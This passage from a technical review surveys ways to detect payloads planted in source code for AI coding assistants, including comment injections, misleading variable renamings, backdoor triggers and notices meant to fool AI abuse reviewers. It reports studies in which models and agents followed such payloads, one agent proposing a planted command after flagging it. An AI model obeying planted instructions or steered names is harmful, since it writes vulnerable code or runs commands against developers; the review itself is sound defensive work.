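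The effect was much smaller when the rest of the code contained the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable that nearby code already determined, and changed only that variable's name. Accuracy changed by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and no change from the original was statistically significant. An influence test may therefore raise fewer false alarms on questions that can be answered from the code alone. The models in both experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may depend less on names.

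Two earlier detectors for poisoned models had this problem. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that removes one line at a time and looks for a line whose removal reverses the model's prediction. It caught nearly every trigger but also flagged 55 percent of the clean samples in one task and 75 percent in the other. In the C samples, 39 percent of the false alarms were single curly braces, whose removal breaks the syntax. CodeSentinel avoids that particular error by replacing nodes in ways that keep the code valid.

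In *CodePurify*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed that masking almost any statement in clean code noticeably changed the model's confidence, while in poisoned code only masking the trigger had a large effect. They therefore used entropy to measure how evenly the changes were spread across the program, and treated a concentrated pattern as suspicious. This suits a model that an attacker has trained to react to one trigger. But an injected payload acts on a normal model, where a useful comment may also affect confidence more than everything around it and so look suspicious.

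*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suggests that a model would not reliably tell a defender which parts of a file influenced it. In the paper, removing some context words changed a model's output even though the model judged that removing them would make no difference.

### Comparing the file's influence with the user's

Harmless text also influences a model, so a detector needs a standard for how much influence is too much. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, compares the influence of each piece of retrieved text with that of the user's request. When an agent proposes a sensitive action, CausalArmor uses a smaller model to measure how much less likely the action becomes without the request, and without each piece of text. It flags any piece whose influence is close to or greater than the request's.

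This rule would work badly for code completion, where the surrounding file is supposed to determine the output and the request may be only a cursor position. It suits an agent that edits code and runs commands better, because a comment in an imported file should rarely influence a shell command more than the user does. But a developer may ask such an agent to follow a project's build instructions, and so want a file to determine the commands.

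*AgentSentry* (2026) replays an agent's step after replacing the user's request, cleaning the retrieved content, or both. If the agent proposes the same action whatever the user asked for, but stops once the content is cleaned, the content probably caused the action. This could catch a payload that triggers a command in an agentic editor. But both systems were built for general tool-using agents, so their results don't show how they would handle source code full of useful comments.

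### Looking inside the model

A defender who runs the protected model can also examine its internal activity without deleting anything. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) reports 96.9 to 99.6 percent accuracy on prose for a detector that uses gradients and the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output).

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey's *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compared five internal detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. It scored successful and unsuccessful injections separately, each against the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the AUROC of two of the detectors.

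| Detector | Model | Successful injections | Unsuccessful injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Qwen | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention shifts away from the user's task, which is close to measuring an injection's influence. PIShield is a classifier trained to detect whether an injection is present. Attention Tracker is more useful to a defender who mainly wants to stop attacks that work. But the injections were in documents such as support tickets, and a model reading code usually has to attend to the file even when there is no injection.

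Internal detectors may also score highly for a trivial reason. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics about a conversation, mostly the position of the text, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test for such detectors. A detector for code could learn a similar shortcut if the payloads in its training set were always in the first comment.

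The few results on code are weaker. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, which also uses the model's internal representations. Neither reliably separated clean from poisoned training samples when the attack had no explicit trigger.

*DRAINCODE* (2026) is closer to the case of injected payloads. The attack plants tuned fragments in code that a model retrieves, to make its answers needlessly long. The researchers scored clean and poisoned code samples from two benchmarks, RepoEval and Odex, with three detectors:

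| Detector | AUROC on RepoEval | AUROC on Odex |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Classifier on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| CodeBERT fine-tuned as a classifier | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on RepoEval, even though the fragments were hard to read. The researchers attribute this to the surrounding code hiding the fragments, which is consistent with dilution. The hidden states contained more useful information, but the classifier's threshold was badly placed, so it found only 26 percent of the poisoned samples on RepoEval and 31 percent on Odex. CodeBERT, a small model that takes the code itself as input and needs no access to the protected model, did better on both benchmarks.

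## Can classifiers, AI reviewers and static analysers find the payloads?

The fine-tuned CodeBERT that did best in the DRAINCODE tests is a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and poisoned code. Unlike a perplexity score, a classifier can flag a probable phrase if attackers tend to use it, but it can learn only from payloads that somebody has already collected.

### Classifiers trained on poisoned code

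CodeGarrison uses three existing models to convert each code sample into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content, and feeds them to a neural network. CodeBERT's embeddings were the most useful, giving 92.5 percent accuracy on their own and 95.0 percent when combined with those of the other two models. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* tests CodeGarrison on four attacks that poison training data. DAMP renames variables and can add unused code, while the other three only rename.

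| Attack | CodeGarrison, trained on all four attacks (% accuracy) | CodeGarrison, trained without this attack (% accuracy) | ONION (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 93.1 | 92.5 | 91.1 |
| MHM | 95.5 | 95.1 | 90.8 |
| ALERT | 94.9 | 93.8 | 91.1 |
| CodeFooler | 90.3 | 60.9 | 89.3 |

Leaving DAMP, MHM or ALERT out of CodeGarrison's training made little difference, probably because the remaining attacks changed names in similar ways. CodeFooler, which the developers adapted from an attack on prose, often picks long or meaningless names. A person would find these names the most suspicious, yet CodeGarrison did far worse on CodeFooler when it hadn't trained on it. It seems to have learned the patterns of particular attacks rather than what makes a name odd.

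ONION's accuracy of about 90 percent is surprising, since it flagged more clean samples than poisoned ones in the KillBadCode tests. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of clean and poisoned samples. If nine in ten were clean, a detector that flagged nothing would be 90 percent accurate. So CodeGarrison's lead of one to five points over ONION is hard to interpret.

### A model that judges names

In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model called EP-Shield to recognise unnatural names in code. They collected more than 50,000 programs in which a renaming attack had misled CodeBERT, CodeGPT or PLBART, three small code models. GPT-4 rated how natural each program's names were, from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ratings. EP-Shield can flag code with a low rating and replace the unnatural names.

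GPT-4 gave low average ratings to all four attacks, from 1.16 for MHM to 2.33 for Beam-Attack. ALERT averaged 1.94, although its developers had limited it to plausible substitutes and human judges had found its names natural. However, GPT-4's task was easier than a deployed detector's, because its prompt included the original program and identified the other version as adversarial. A deployed detector receives one file, with no indication of whether anyone has changed it.

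Six programmers also rated the programs. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with EP-Shield's and −0.03 with perplexity. Perplexity therefore gave almost no information about which renamings people found odd, perhaps because a few names barely change a program's average perplexity.

When set to flag every program rated 2 or lower, EP-Shield wrongly flagged 3.9 to 9.5 percent of clean programs, depending on the task. At a false-positive rate of 6 percent, a repository with one poisoned file in 10,000 would produce about 600 false alarms for each real one. A threshold of 2 would also miss many payloads. In code summarisation, GPT-4 rated 43 to 47 percent of Beam-Attack's programs 3 or higher, even when it had the originals for comparison. Raising the threshold to 3 would catch more of them but would also flag 7 to 17 percent of clean programs.

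EP-Shield's rewriting worked better than its detection. It restored CodeBERT's correct answer for 91 to 99 percent of attacked programs, depending on the task. These rates may be too high, because the researchers discarded programs that GPT-4 failed to repair and appear to have taken the test programs from the rest. EP-Shield restored only 69 to 77 percent when the task was identifying a program's author, which it had not trained on. Changing names also removes evidence of who wrote the program.

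### General injection classifiers

Several ready-made classifiers look for prompt injections in any kind of text. They have mostly been tested on prose, and the test closest to source code used the outputs of software tools, such as database records in JSON format. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false positives on harmless outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks for AI agents. One classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo outputs and 66.9 percent of τ-bench outputs. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, blocking the flagged ones would have stopped 69.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks.

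Other classifiers had far fewer false positives. Meta's two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged at most 0.6 percent of AgentDojo outputs, and Wolf Defender flagged 0.9 percent. A defender also needs the classifier to catch attacks, since one that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. The classifiers ranked in a similar order on both benchmarks, but results on ordinary text didn't predict results on tool outputs. A defender should therefore measure false positives on the code the classifier will screen.

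Even a classifier that perfectly recognised instructions to an AI would raise false alarms on real repositories. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) surveyed GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI and found that a dominant source was developers directing their own agents. To tell these instructions apart from an attack, the defender needs to know who wrote them and what they are for.

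### AI reviewers read the payload too

An AI reviewer, a language model that reads the whole program and decides whether it is malicious, can take the code's purpose into account. It can compare what a comment claims with what the code does, but the comment may also influence its verdict.

In March 2026, Cloudflare found scripts on Workers, its service for running customers' code, that were written to mislead the AI models it uses to detect abuse. One contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI in several languages. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), published in April, describes a test of similar notices on seven unnamed models. The researchers added the notices as comments to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, and made 18,400 calls to the models.

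The effect depended on the model, the number of comments and the language used. With 1 to 20 comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90 to as low as 67 percent. Another cheaper model detected 91 percent of the scripts when they contained 1,000 comments, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. A few comments hardly changed the detection rate of one of the strongest models, but 1,000 comments raised it from 67 to 76 percent. Russian notices raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points.

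Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of the file the comments took up. Detection averaged 67.3 percent without added comments, 53.3 percent when comments made up less than 1 percent of the file, and 99 percent when they made up more than a quarter. The company concludes that the comments are best at evading detection when they make up a small proportion of the file.

File size may explain much of this pattern. Twenty comments make up a much smaller share of a large file than of a small one, so the group with few comments probably contained mostly large files. The models detected nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18 percent of those over 3 megabytes, with or without notices. In one size group, adding 20 comments raised the detection rate by 4.9 points.

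All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test doesn't measure the false positive rate. A model that labelled every script malicious would have scored 100 percent. With 1,000 or more comments, two of the strongest models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. An automated system has to hold the script when this happens, or an attacker could get one through by making the reviewer fail.

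A perplexity filter would probably do worst on the most repetitive scripts. After many copies of a notice, a model can predict the next copy almost perfectly, so adding more copies lowers the file's perplexity. The same repetition can be a warning sign to an AI reviewer.

A model can flag a risk and still act on it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests of coding editors, Cursor running Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a planted instruction as a sensitive operation and prompted the developer to review the commands. It then proposed the first command. If the developer had allowed commands to run automatically, that command could have run before they read the warning.

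*ALIBI* (2026), a study of deceptive comments aimed at AI vulnerability detectors, proposes stricter instructions for the reviewer. In one version, the model may accept a claim in a comment only if the code confirms it. In a stronger version, it must reach a verdict from the code alone and change that verdict only if it finds a real mistake in its reasoning. In both versions, the payload is still in the model's input when it first judges the code.

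### Removing comments and names

Deleting every comment before the model sees the file avoids this problem. A parser that keeps comments can locate them exactly, so the defender needs no threshold and no examples of attacks. Deletion removes both fluent instructions and tuned fragments in comments, but leaves payloads in strings, names, dead code and Python docstrings, which parse as strings.

Cloudflare recommends removing comments from code before AI reviewers read it, and calls this step "trivial but highly effective". Jenko, Mündler and colleagues tested a similar step for code completion in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2025), which introduced INSEC. When they replaced the comments in HumanEval tasks with stubs, StarCoder models and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct produced 89.6 percent as many correct completions as before. The researchers doubt that developers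 would accept this loss.

That loss is still much smaller than the loss from the perplexity filter in the same paper, at the threshold that caught most attacks. Removing comments would stop every INSEC payload, since all of them are comments, but would lose about one correct completion in ten. The completion service would have to remove them, because INSEC's malicious editor extension adds the comment just before the request leaves the developer's machine.

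Milder measures did little to stop the attack. Jenko and colleagues reran it using only basic English characters, and it still raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate of insecure completions from 17.1 to 73.1 percent. Adding a comment that asked for secure code lowered the rate under attack only from 76 to 62 percent, against 22 percent without an attack, even though the attacker had not adapted to the comment.

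*ALIBI* rejects removing all comments because earlier studies found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. It proposes two compromises. In the first, a separate call to the model analyses a copy without comments, and the reviewer then gets that analysis along with the full file. Comments can't influence the first analysis, but they can still influence the final verdict. In the second, another model deletes only the comments that the visible code can't confirm. That model has to read the payload, and it may also delete useful comments, since comments often record facts that the code doesn't show, such as a bug in another system.

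A defender can also replace the names in code with neutral placeholders, as Cloudflare suggests. This removes any message hidden in a name, but it also removes the meaning that programmers put there. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, placeholders made GPT-4o-mini less accurate.

For dead code, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, prompted GPT-4 to undo the changes itself. The test programs contained false branches and pointless print statements that an algorithm had tuned on a much smaller model, and GPT-4 had to pick each function's name from 500 candidates. Without the defence, the attack success rate was 21 percent. It fell to 14 percent when the prompt explained how to reverse the changes, and to 4 percent when a language model wrote that prompt after seeing pairs of altered and original programs. The defence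 thus relied on examples of altered code. The payloads also contained no instructions, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4 could clean up code containing instructions meant to redirect it.

### Screening the output

A defender can instead let the model read everything, then check what it writes. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested this on ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 700 short web request handlers in Python, each with a comment that asked for an insecure feature, and had every model complete them. For comparison, the models also completed 700 ordinary coding tasks.

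Five detectors then scanned the completions for security weaknesses of at least medium severity. They found one in 77.4 percent (StarCoderBase) to 92.3 percent (Granite-4.0-H-Micro-Base) of completions with an insecure comment, and in 1.7 to 5.1 percent of completions for the ordinary tasks. Without the detector that matches known patterns, the rates under attack were about 62 to 79 percent for eight of the models and 46 to 54 percent for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama-13B. Neither model size nor training to follow instructions made a clear difference.

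These figures show that the models follow instructions in comments, but they probably overstate how often a planted comment would succeed. The models were prompted to complete the parts marked by the comments, and the insecure comment was the only description of the task. In a real attack, the developer would usually have asked for something else. The models also had fewer chances to write insecure code in the ordinary tasks, since most of those tasks didn't handle input from web users. Munir and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

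The researchers then tested three of the detectors as screens that a defender might run on every completion. Bandit is a static analyser, which inspects code for known insecure patterns without running it. Taint analysis traces data from a user to dangerous operations, such as database commands. Phi-3 is a small language model that judges whether the code is vulnerable. The table shows how many of the vulnerable completions each screen caught. For the last column, the researchers ignored the tested screen's verdicts when deciding which completions counted as vulnerable, so that no screen was scored against its own output.

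| Screen | Caught, judged by all five detectors (%) | Caught, judged by the other detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Taint analysis | 32.1 | 31.4 |
| Phi-3 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| All three together | 78.4 | 74.5 |

Even the best single screen missed about three in ten vulnerable completions. Across the ten models, an average of 85.3 percent of attacked completions were vulnerable. If all three screens together miss 21.6 percent of those, about 18 in every 100 attacked completions would contain a weakness that none of the screens caught. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so some of these may be completions that the other detectors wrongly flagged as vulnerable.

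False alarms seem less of a problem. All five detectors together flagged no more than 5.1 percent of any model's ordinary completions at medium severity or above, so the three screens can't have flagged more than that at the same level. Some of the flagged completions may have been insecure. The false alarm rate could be higher on harmless code that handles passwords or user input.

Static analysers work better when their rules are chosen for a known type of weakness. Jenko and colleagues counted insecure completions using the CodeQL analyser, with rules chosen for each type of weakness. When they checked 50 cases by hand, 98 percent of the reported weaknesses were real. A defender doesn't know which weakness an attacker will choose, and the attacker can choose one that the rules don't cover.

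How well screening works also depends on the task. If a planted comment raises a student's mark, the output is a number, and no static analyser can detect that it is wrong. With coding agents, checking terminal commands covers only part of the output. Liu and colleagues found that editors often wrote a harmful command into a source file instead, where it would run the next time the developer started the program.

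### Testing a batch of prompts

A defender who can't judge a single completion might still notice that a whole batch looks wrong. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, developed a test called CodeSIFT for this purpose. For each prompt, it measures how far the model's parameters would move if training gave slightly more weight to the code that the model has just written. For generated code z, the score is proportional to

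‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖,

where L(z) is the model's total NLL on z, ∇L(z) is the direction in which the parameters would have to change to alter that loss fastest, and H describes how sharply the average training loss curves. The researchers expected insecure code to be rare in the training data and so to need a larger shift. CodeSIFT compares the batch's average score with that of a batch of harmless prompts, and flags the new batch if its average is significantly higher.

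The tests used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and prompts that tend to produce insecure code without naming the weakness. For prompts about logins and access control, AUROC was roughly 0.6 to 0.85 at the lowest share of bad prompts and close to 1 when 40 to 50 percent were bad. For prompts about cloud services and networks, it peaked at 0.88 to 0.98. The false positive rate stayed close to the chosen level, from 1 to 9 percent. Bandit did well on DeepSeek-Coder's outputs but stayed near chance on those of the other two models. The taint tracker and another static analyser, Semgrep, often did worse than chance.

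When bad prompts are rare, CodeSIFT's test has the same dilution problem as whole-file perplexity. Suppose bad prompts score two standard deviations above harmless ones, and each batch has 200 prompts. Two bad prompts would raise the batch's average by 0.02 standard deviations, but the standard error of the difference between two batch averages is 0.1. A test that flags 5 percent of clean batches would flag only about 7 percent of batches with two bad prompts. It would flag nearly every batch with 80. CodeSIFT also can't identify which prompt in a batch is bad, and it needs access to the model's parameters. It could reveal a widespread attack on a completion service, but it wouldn't protect a developer who opens one poisoned file.

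### What each approach needs and misses

| Approach | Needs | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples of attacks, and harmless code to measure false alarms | Payloads like those in its training data, including fluent ones | Unfamiliar kinds of payload |
| AI reviewer | A capable model and a safe rule for unreadable answers | Conspicuous instructions, and malicious behaviour in small files | Malicious code in very large files, and cases where the payload changes the verdict |
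| Removing comments and neutralising names | A parser, and some loss of accuracy | Every payload in the text it removes | Payloads in strings and dead code |
| Screening the output | Output that a tool can check | Known kinds of insecure code | Weaknesses outside its rules, and false marks or verdicts |
| Testing a batch | The model's parameters and many prompts | Attacks that affect a large share of prompts | Isolated payloads |

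## Can anything detect a payload that contains no instruction?

Removing comments or screening for suspicious text helps only if the attacker added text. An attacker can instead rename variables and functions, which adds no instructions or statements and leaves the program's behavior unchanged. But coding assistants use names to infer code's purpose, so misleading names can lead them to write insecure code.

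### Renaming shared code

XOXO, one of the attacks in the CodeSentinel tests, works this way. *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can commit changes to a shared project and renames things in code that a colleague's assistant is likely to read. The paper surveyed seven assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor. All seven gathered code from the project automatically, and none let the developer view, limit or log what it had gathered.

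In one demonstration, renaming a single variable made GitHub Copilot write a database search that was open to SQL injection, in which an outsider's input runs as a database command. With the original name, Copilot wrote a safe search. GitHub has since fixed the flaw.

The main experiments used eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The models had to solve short Python problems, each presented with three solved problems from the same collection as context. The attack caused bugs in an average of 83.67 percent of the tasks that the models had solved correctly without it. In 52.26 percent of tasks on a separate security benchmark, it caused the models to write code that still worked but contained vulnerabilities.

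These rates count a task as a success if any of the renamings tried on it worked, and the vulnerability attacks took an average of about 2,900 to 5,900 queries per task, depending on the model. The results therefore show that a harmful renaming often exists, but they don't measure how often a given renaming works. The security benchmark was also small. The models' scores before the attack were all multiples of 4 percent, which would fit 25 tasks. If there were 25, Claude's vulnerability rate of 40 percent means four of the ten tasks it had originally solved safely.

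Štorek and colleagues also tried adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the attack so that it learns to resist them. Afterward, the attack still succeeded 99.4 percent of the time on CodeBERT and 99.9 percent on GraphCodeBERT. Only CodeT5+ became harder to attack, with the success rate falling about 10 points to 87.4 percent. The researchers think the attack exploits a general inconsistency in how models treat equivalent programs, which a set of examples can't fix.

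That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. All three models were small classifiers that detect defects in C code. They were only about 62 percent accurate before the attack, so many of their correct answers were probably easy to overturn. Nobody fine-tuned the larger models that write code.

### Steering agents toward a chosen weakness

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more targeted attack. The attacker publishes a renamed Python file without knowing which agent or model will read it. The attacker wants the agent to introduce one particular weakness, such as unsafe handling of stored data, when a developer asks it to complete the file.

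The researchers took files from 31 popular GitHub projects and removed the lines that two security scanners had flagged, leaving gaps for the agents to fill. They kept a file only if none of ten completions of its clean version contained the target weakness. They compared three kinds of renaming in six agents, all running Qwen-3.5-27B. The table shows how often the finished code contained the target weakness.

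| Agent | Random names (%) | Neutral names (%) | NameTrap names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.7 | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| Claude Code | 10.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Codex | 7.1 | 3.9 | 24.7 |
| mini-swe-agent | 5.6 | 8.0 | 26.7 |
| Aider | 20.0 | 8.0 | 56.0 |
| OpenHands | 10.4 | 1.3 | 23.4 |
| Average | 11.8 | 6.6 | 31.1 |

The choice of names clearly matters, since NameTrap's names led to the weakness more often than random or neutral names in every agent. But clean files may sometimes lead to it too. A file that did so in 6.6 percent of completions would still have about an even chance of producing ten in a row without the weakness, so some of the weaknesses that appeared after neutral renaming might have appeared without any renaming. The NameTrap rates also exclude files for which the attack found no suitable names.

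Across ten models in three of the agents, the mean success rate was 22.3 percent. Rates ranged from 5.0 percent for GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode to 75.0 percent for Gemma-4-31B in the same agent, though Gemma's rate in Codex was only 11.8 percent. Some of these figures come from very few files. The 75 percent is consistent with four files with ten completions each. Most of the ten models were small or medium-sized, and none was among the strongest available in October 2026.

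The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to avoid known types of vulnerability. This reminder only lowered the mean success rate from 22.3 to 19.2 percent. The rate fell in 13 of the 30 combinations of agent and model, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two. With so few files, many of these changes could be due to chance. Chang and colleagues suggest that the reminder has little effect because the names make the insecure choice look like an accepted convention of the project, without contradicting the reminder.

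### What the seven analysers were looking for

Chang and colleagues ran seven security analysers on the renamed files before any agent had completed them. Three were language models (CodeGemma, CodeAstra-7B and GPT-5.4-mini) and four were static analysers (Bandit, Semgrep, CodeShield and CodeQL). The test covered 67 pairs of clean and renamed files for OpenCode, 108 for Claude Code and 121 for Codex. No analyser reported the target weakness in any renamed file.

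The analysers were correct to report no vulnerability, because the agent had not yet written the vulnerable code. For Bandit and Semgrep, this result was almost guaranteed, since the researchers had used those two scanners to find and remove the vulnerable lines. CodeShield had no rule for one of the four weaknesses.

Chang and colleagues make the same point about the language models, which assessed whether the existing code was vulnerable, not whether its names would mislead someone extending it. A prompt could instead ask the reviewer to look for misleading names, such as those that imply a safety check the code never performs. The paper doesn't test such a prompt, and the reviewer might have little evidence if the relevant code is missing.

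The seven zeros therefore show that scanning a file for vulnerabilities does not protect against NameTrap. They provide almost no evidence about injection detectors or perplexity filters, because the researchers tested neither.

### What perplexity can register in a name

Random names should raise perplexity. In *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), shuffling variable names in Java made the affected expressions harder to predict, though less so for names that were already improbable. A natural name may leave perplexity almost unchanged or even lower it.

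Suppose an attacker renames five variables in the earlier example's 1,000-token file, which has a mean NLL of 1.0. As invented figures, let each original name have two tokens with a total NLL of 6 where it first appears, a random replacement four tokens with a total of 32, and a natural replacement two tokens with a total of 7. If we ignore later appearances, which a model can largely copy, random names raise the file's mean to 1.12 and natural names raise it to 1.005. Both are far below the example's threshold of 1.70.

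A ten-token window around the first appearance of a name does better. If the other tokens have an NLL of 1.0, the window's average NLL is 3.8 with the random name and 1.5 with the natural one. A windowed filter might therefore detect random names, but these were much less effective than NameTrap's names. EP-Shield, which Mu and colleagues trained to replace unnatural names, has the same limit.

Some of XOXO's replacement names may be easier to notice than the paper suggests. In the Copilot demonstration, the new name was close to the original. But for the benchmarks, Štorek and colleagues took names from other people's Python code, and in the three benchmark cases they print, the new name has little to do with the function it appears in. They call the changes natural because the altered code scored above 94 out of 100 on CodeBLEU for every model. But CodeBLEU measures similarity to the original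 code, so changing one or two names in a long passage will give a high score even if the names are absurd.

A defender who has the original file can compare the two versions. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) tested this on harmless changes to Java code, including renamings, after developers had rated the changes as natural or unnatural. The cross-entropy of the changed code alone separated the two groups no better than chance (AUROC 0.40 to 0.49). It mostly reflected how predictable the original code was (correlation 0.96 to 0.99). The relative change in cross-entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.70.

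A defender can make this comparison when an attacker commits a renaming to a project the defender already has, as in XOXO, but may not be able to for a file downloaded from the web. Even with the original to compare against, an AUROC of 0.70 is modest, and the test measured whether a change looked natural, not whether it was an attack.

### An honest developer could choose the same names

If an attacker and an honest developer give a function the same name and their files are otherwise identical, any detector that uses only the file must give both the same score. This is the extreme case of the total variation limit.

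Names chosen without malicious intent can also affect a model as an attacker's names do. In the 2024 study of program repair, code changes that developers considered natural altered the results of seven repair tools for 8.8 to 29.4 percent of bugs, depending on the tool. Renaming alone altered 7.3 to 22.4 percent of the results where it could be applied. Some of the changes improved the repairs. These tools are old by late-2026 standards, but in the NameTrap experiments a newer model, Qwen-3.5-27B, also wrote the target weaknesses in some completions after neutral renaming.

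*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines a related problem without an attacker. It compares repositories that differ only in whether existing code with a similar purpose is secure, to measure how much agents copy the patterns they find. A scanner can look for the insecure code in those repositories, but when the payload is a misleading name, the existing code may be safe and give a scanner nothing to detect.

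However, a defender may not need to know whether a name was malicious. A file that repeatedly leads an agent to write vulnerable code is a problem whoever wrote it, so measuring the file's effect is more useful than measuring its author's intent.

### Testing a file before use

A defender can measure the effect by having an agent complete a task with the file several times and scanning the results. Suppose every poisoned file leads to the weakness in 31.1 percent of runs and every harmless file in 6.6 percent, which are the averages for NameTrap and neutral names. A defender who runs the agent ten times per file and rejects files with at least three insecure results would catch about 65 percent of poisoned files and reject 2.4 percent of harmless ones. Real files would be harder to separate because their rates vary.

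The test is also expensive, and the defender has to guess what task the developer will later set. The result also depends on the model used. Files that NameTrap built with Qwen-3.5-4B in OpenCode led that model to produce command injection, a weakness that lets an outsider run commands on the computer, in 20 percent of its completions. The rate was 100 percent for the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B. A defender who tested these files on the small model to save money would have underestimated the danger.

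CodeSentinel's third layer is a version of this idea that uses less computation. The detector's F1 scores of 0.80 on XOXO and 0.77 on ITGen, another renaming attack, suggest that it can detect some influential names. Nobody appears to have tested it on NameTrap, which can change many names in one file, while the third layer replaces only one at a time. Cheng and colleagues also say that CodeSentinel doesn't fully handle triggers spread across many files.

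Replacing all the names at once might work better. A NameTrap file differs from the original only in its names, so making them all neutral should bring the success rate close to the 6.6 percent measured for neutral names. But an agent that edits the project needs the real names to write code that works.

### Tracking where the context came from

Version control systems such as Git already record who changed each line. Štorek and colleagues found that assistants discard this information and combine code from different authors into one block of text. They suggest provenance tracking, which would log the source of each piece of context a model receives. Chang and colleagues also recommend recording which outside files influenced each edit.

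Such a log shows which edits relied on code from outside the project, so reviewers can check those edits more closely, though it can't show whether a name is misleading. If someone later identifies a poisoned file, the team can also use the log to find the code that agents wrote after reading that file. Without a log, the team may have to search the whole project.

Knowing where a file came from can also help if it is a copy of public code. Chang and colleagues warn that an attacker could change the names in a file, then distribute it as a fork of a popular project or submit the changes as a cleanup. Comparing the file with the official version would reveal every changed name without a language model, but a person would still have to decide whether the changes were harmless. Example code from an online tutorial may have no official version to compare with.

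Provenance helps less against the attacker in XOXO, who is a contributor the project already trusts. It is also easier to record what an agent read than what influenced it. An agent may open dozens of files before making one edit, so a full list would give a reviewer little guidance. Štorek and colleagues considered processing code from each source separately, but they think this would require a much better understanding of how models use their context. They also warn that full logs would be expensive to store, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident once a company has withdrawn the model involved.

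Existing tools cover only part of this. *TraceCoder* (2026) keeps a history of each piece of code an agent writes, including which test failure led to which change. The history shows how the code developed, but not who wrote the files the agent read.

### Checking what the agent writes

A security scan can detect the weakness once the agent has written it. Chang and colleagues recommend scanning every change an agent makes before anyone commits it. This would have stopped every successful attack in their experiments, because they counted an attack as successful only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged the finished code.

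That result follows from the definition of success, so it can't be used to estimate how well scanning works. An attack counted as a failure if NameTrap led an agent to write a vulnerability that both scanners missed. Bandit caught only about a fifth of the vulnerable completions in the tests by Munir and colleagues, so NameTrap's true success rate could be higher than reported, and scanning could offer weaker protection than the result suggests.

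The vulnerabilities in XOXO's published examples would be hard for a scanner to find because they come from missing or faulty checks. In one case, GPT-4.1 left out a check for line breaks in text that it placed in a web response header. In another, its code was supposed to accept only addresses within a given domain but accepted any address that ended with the same letters. The rest of the code looked reasonable and passed the ordinary tests. The benchmark detected these errors with security tests written for each task, which a developer's project often won't have.

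Ordinary bugs can be just as hard to notice. For 48.7 percent of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one model under attack wrote incorrect code that still passed more than 90 percent of the tests. A security scanner wouldn't normally look for such errors, so a project would need thorough tests to find them.
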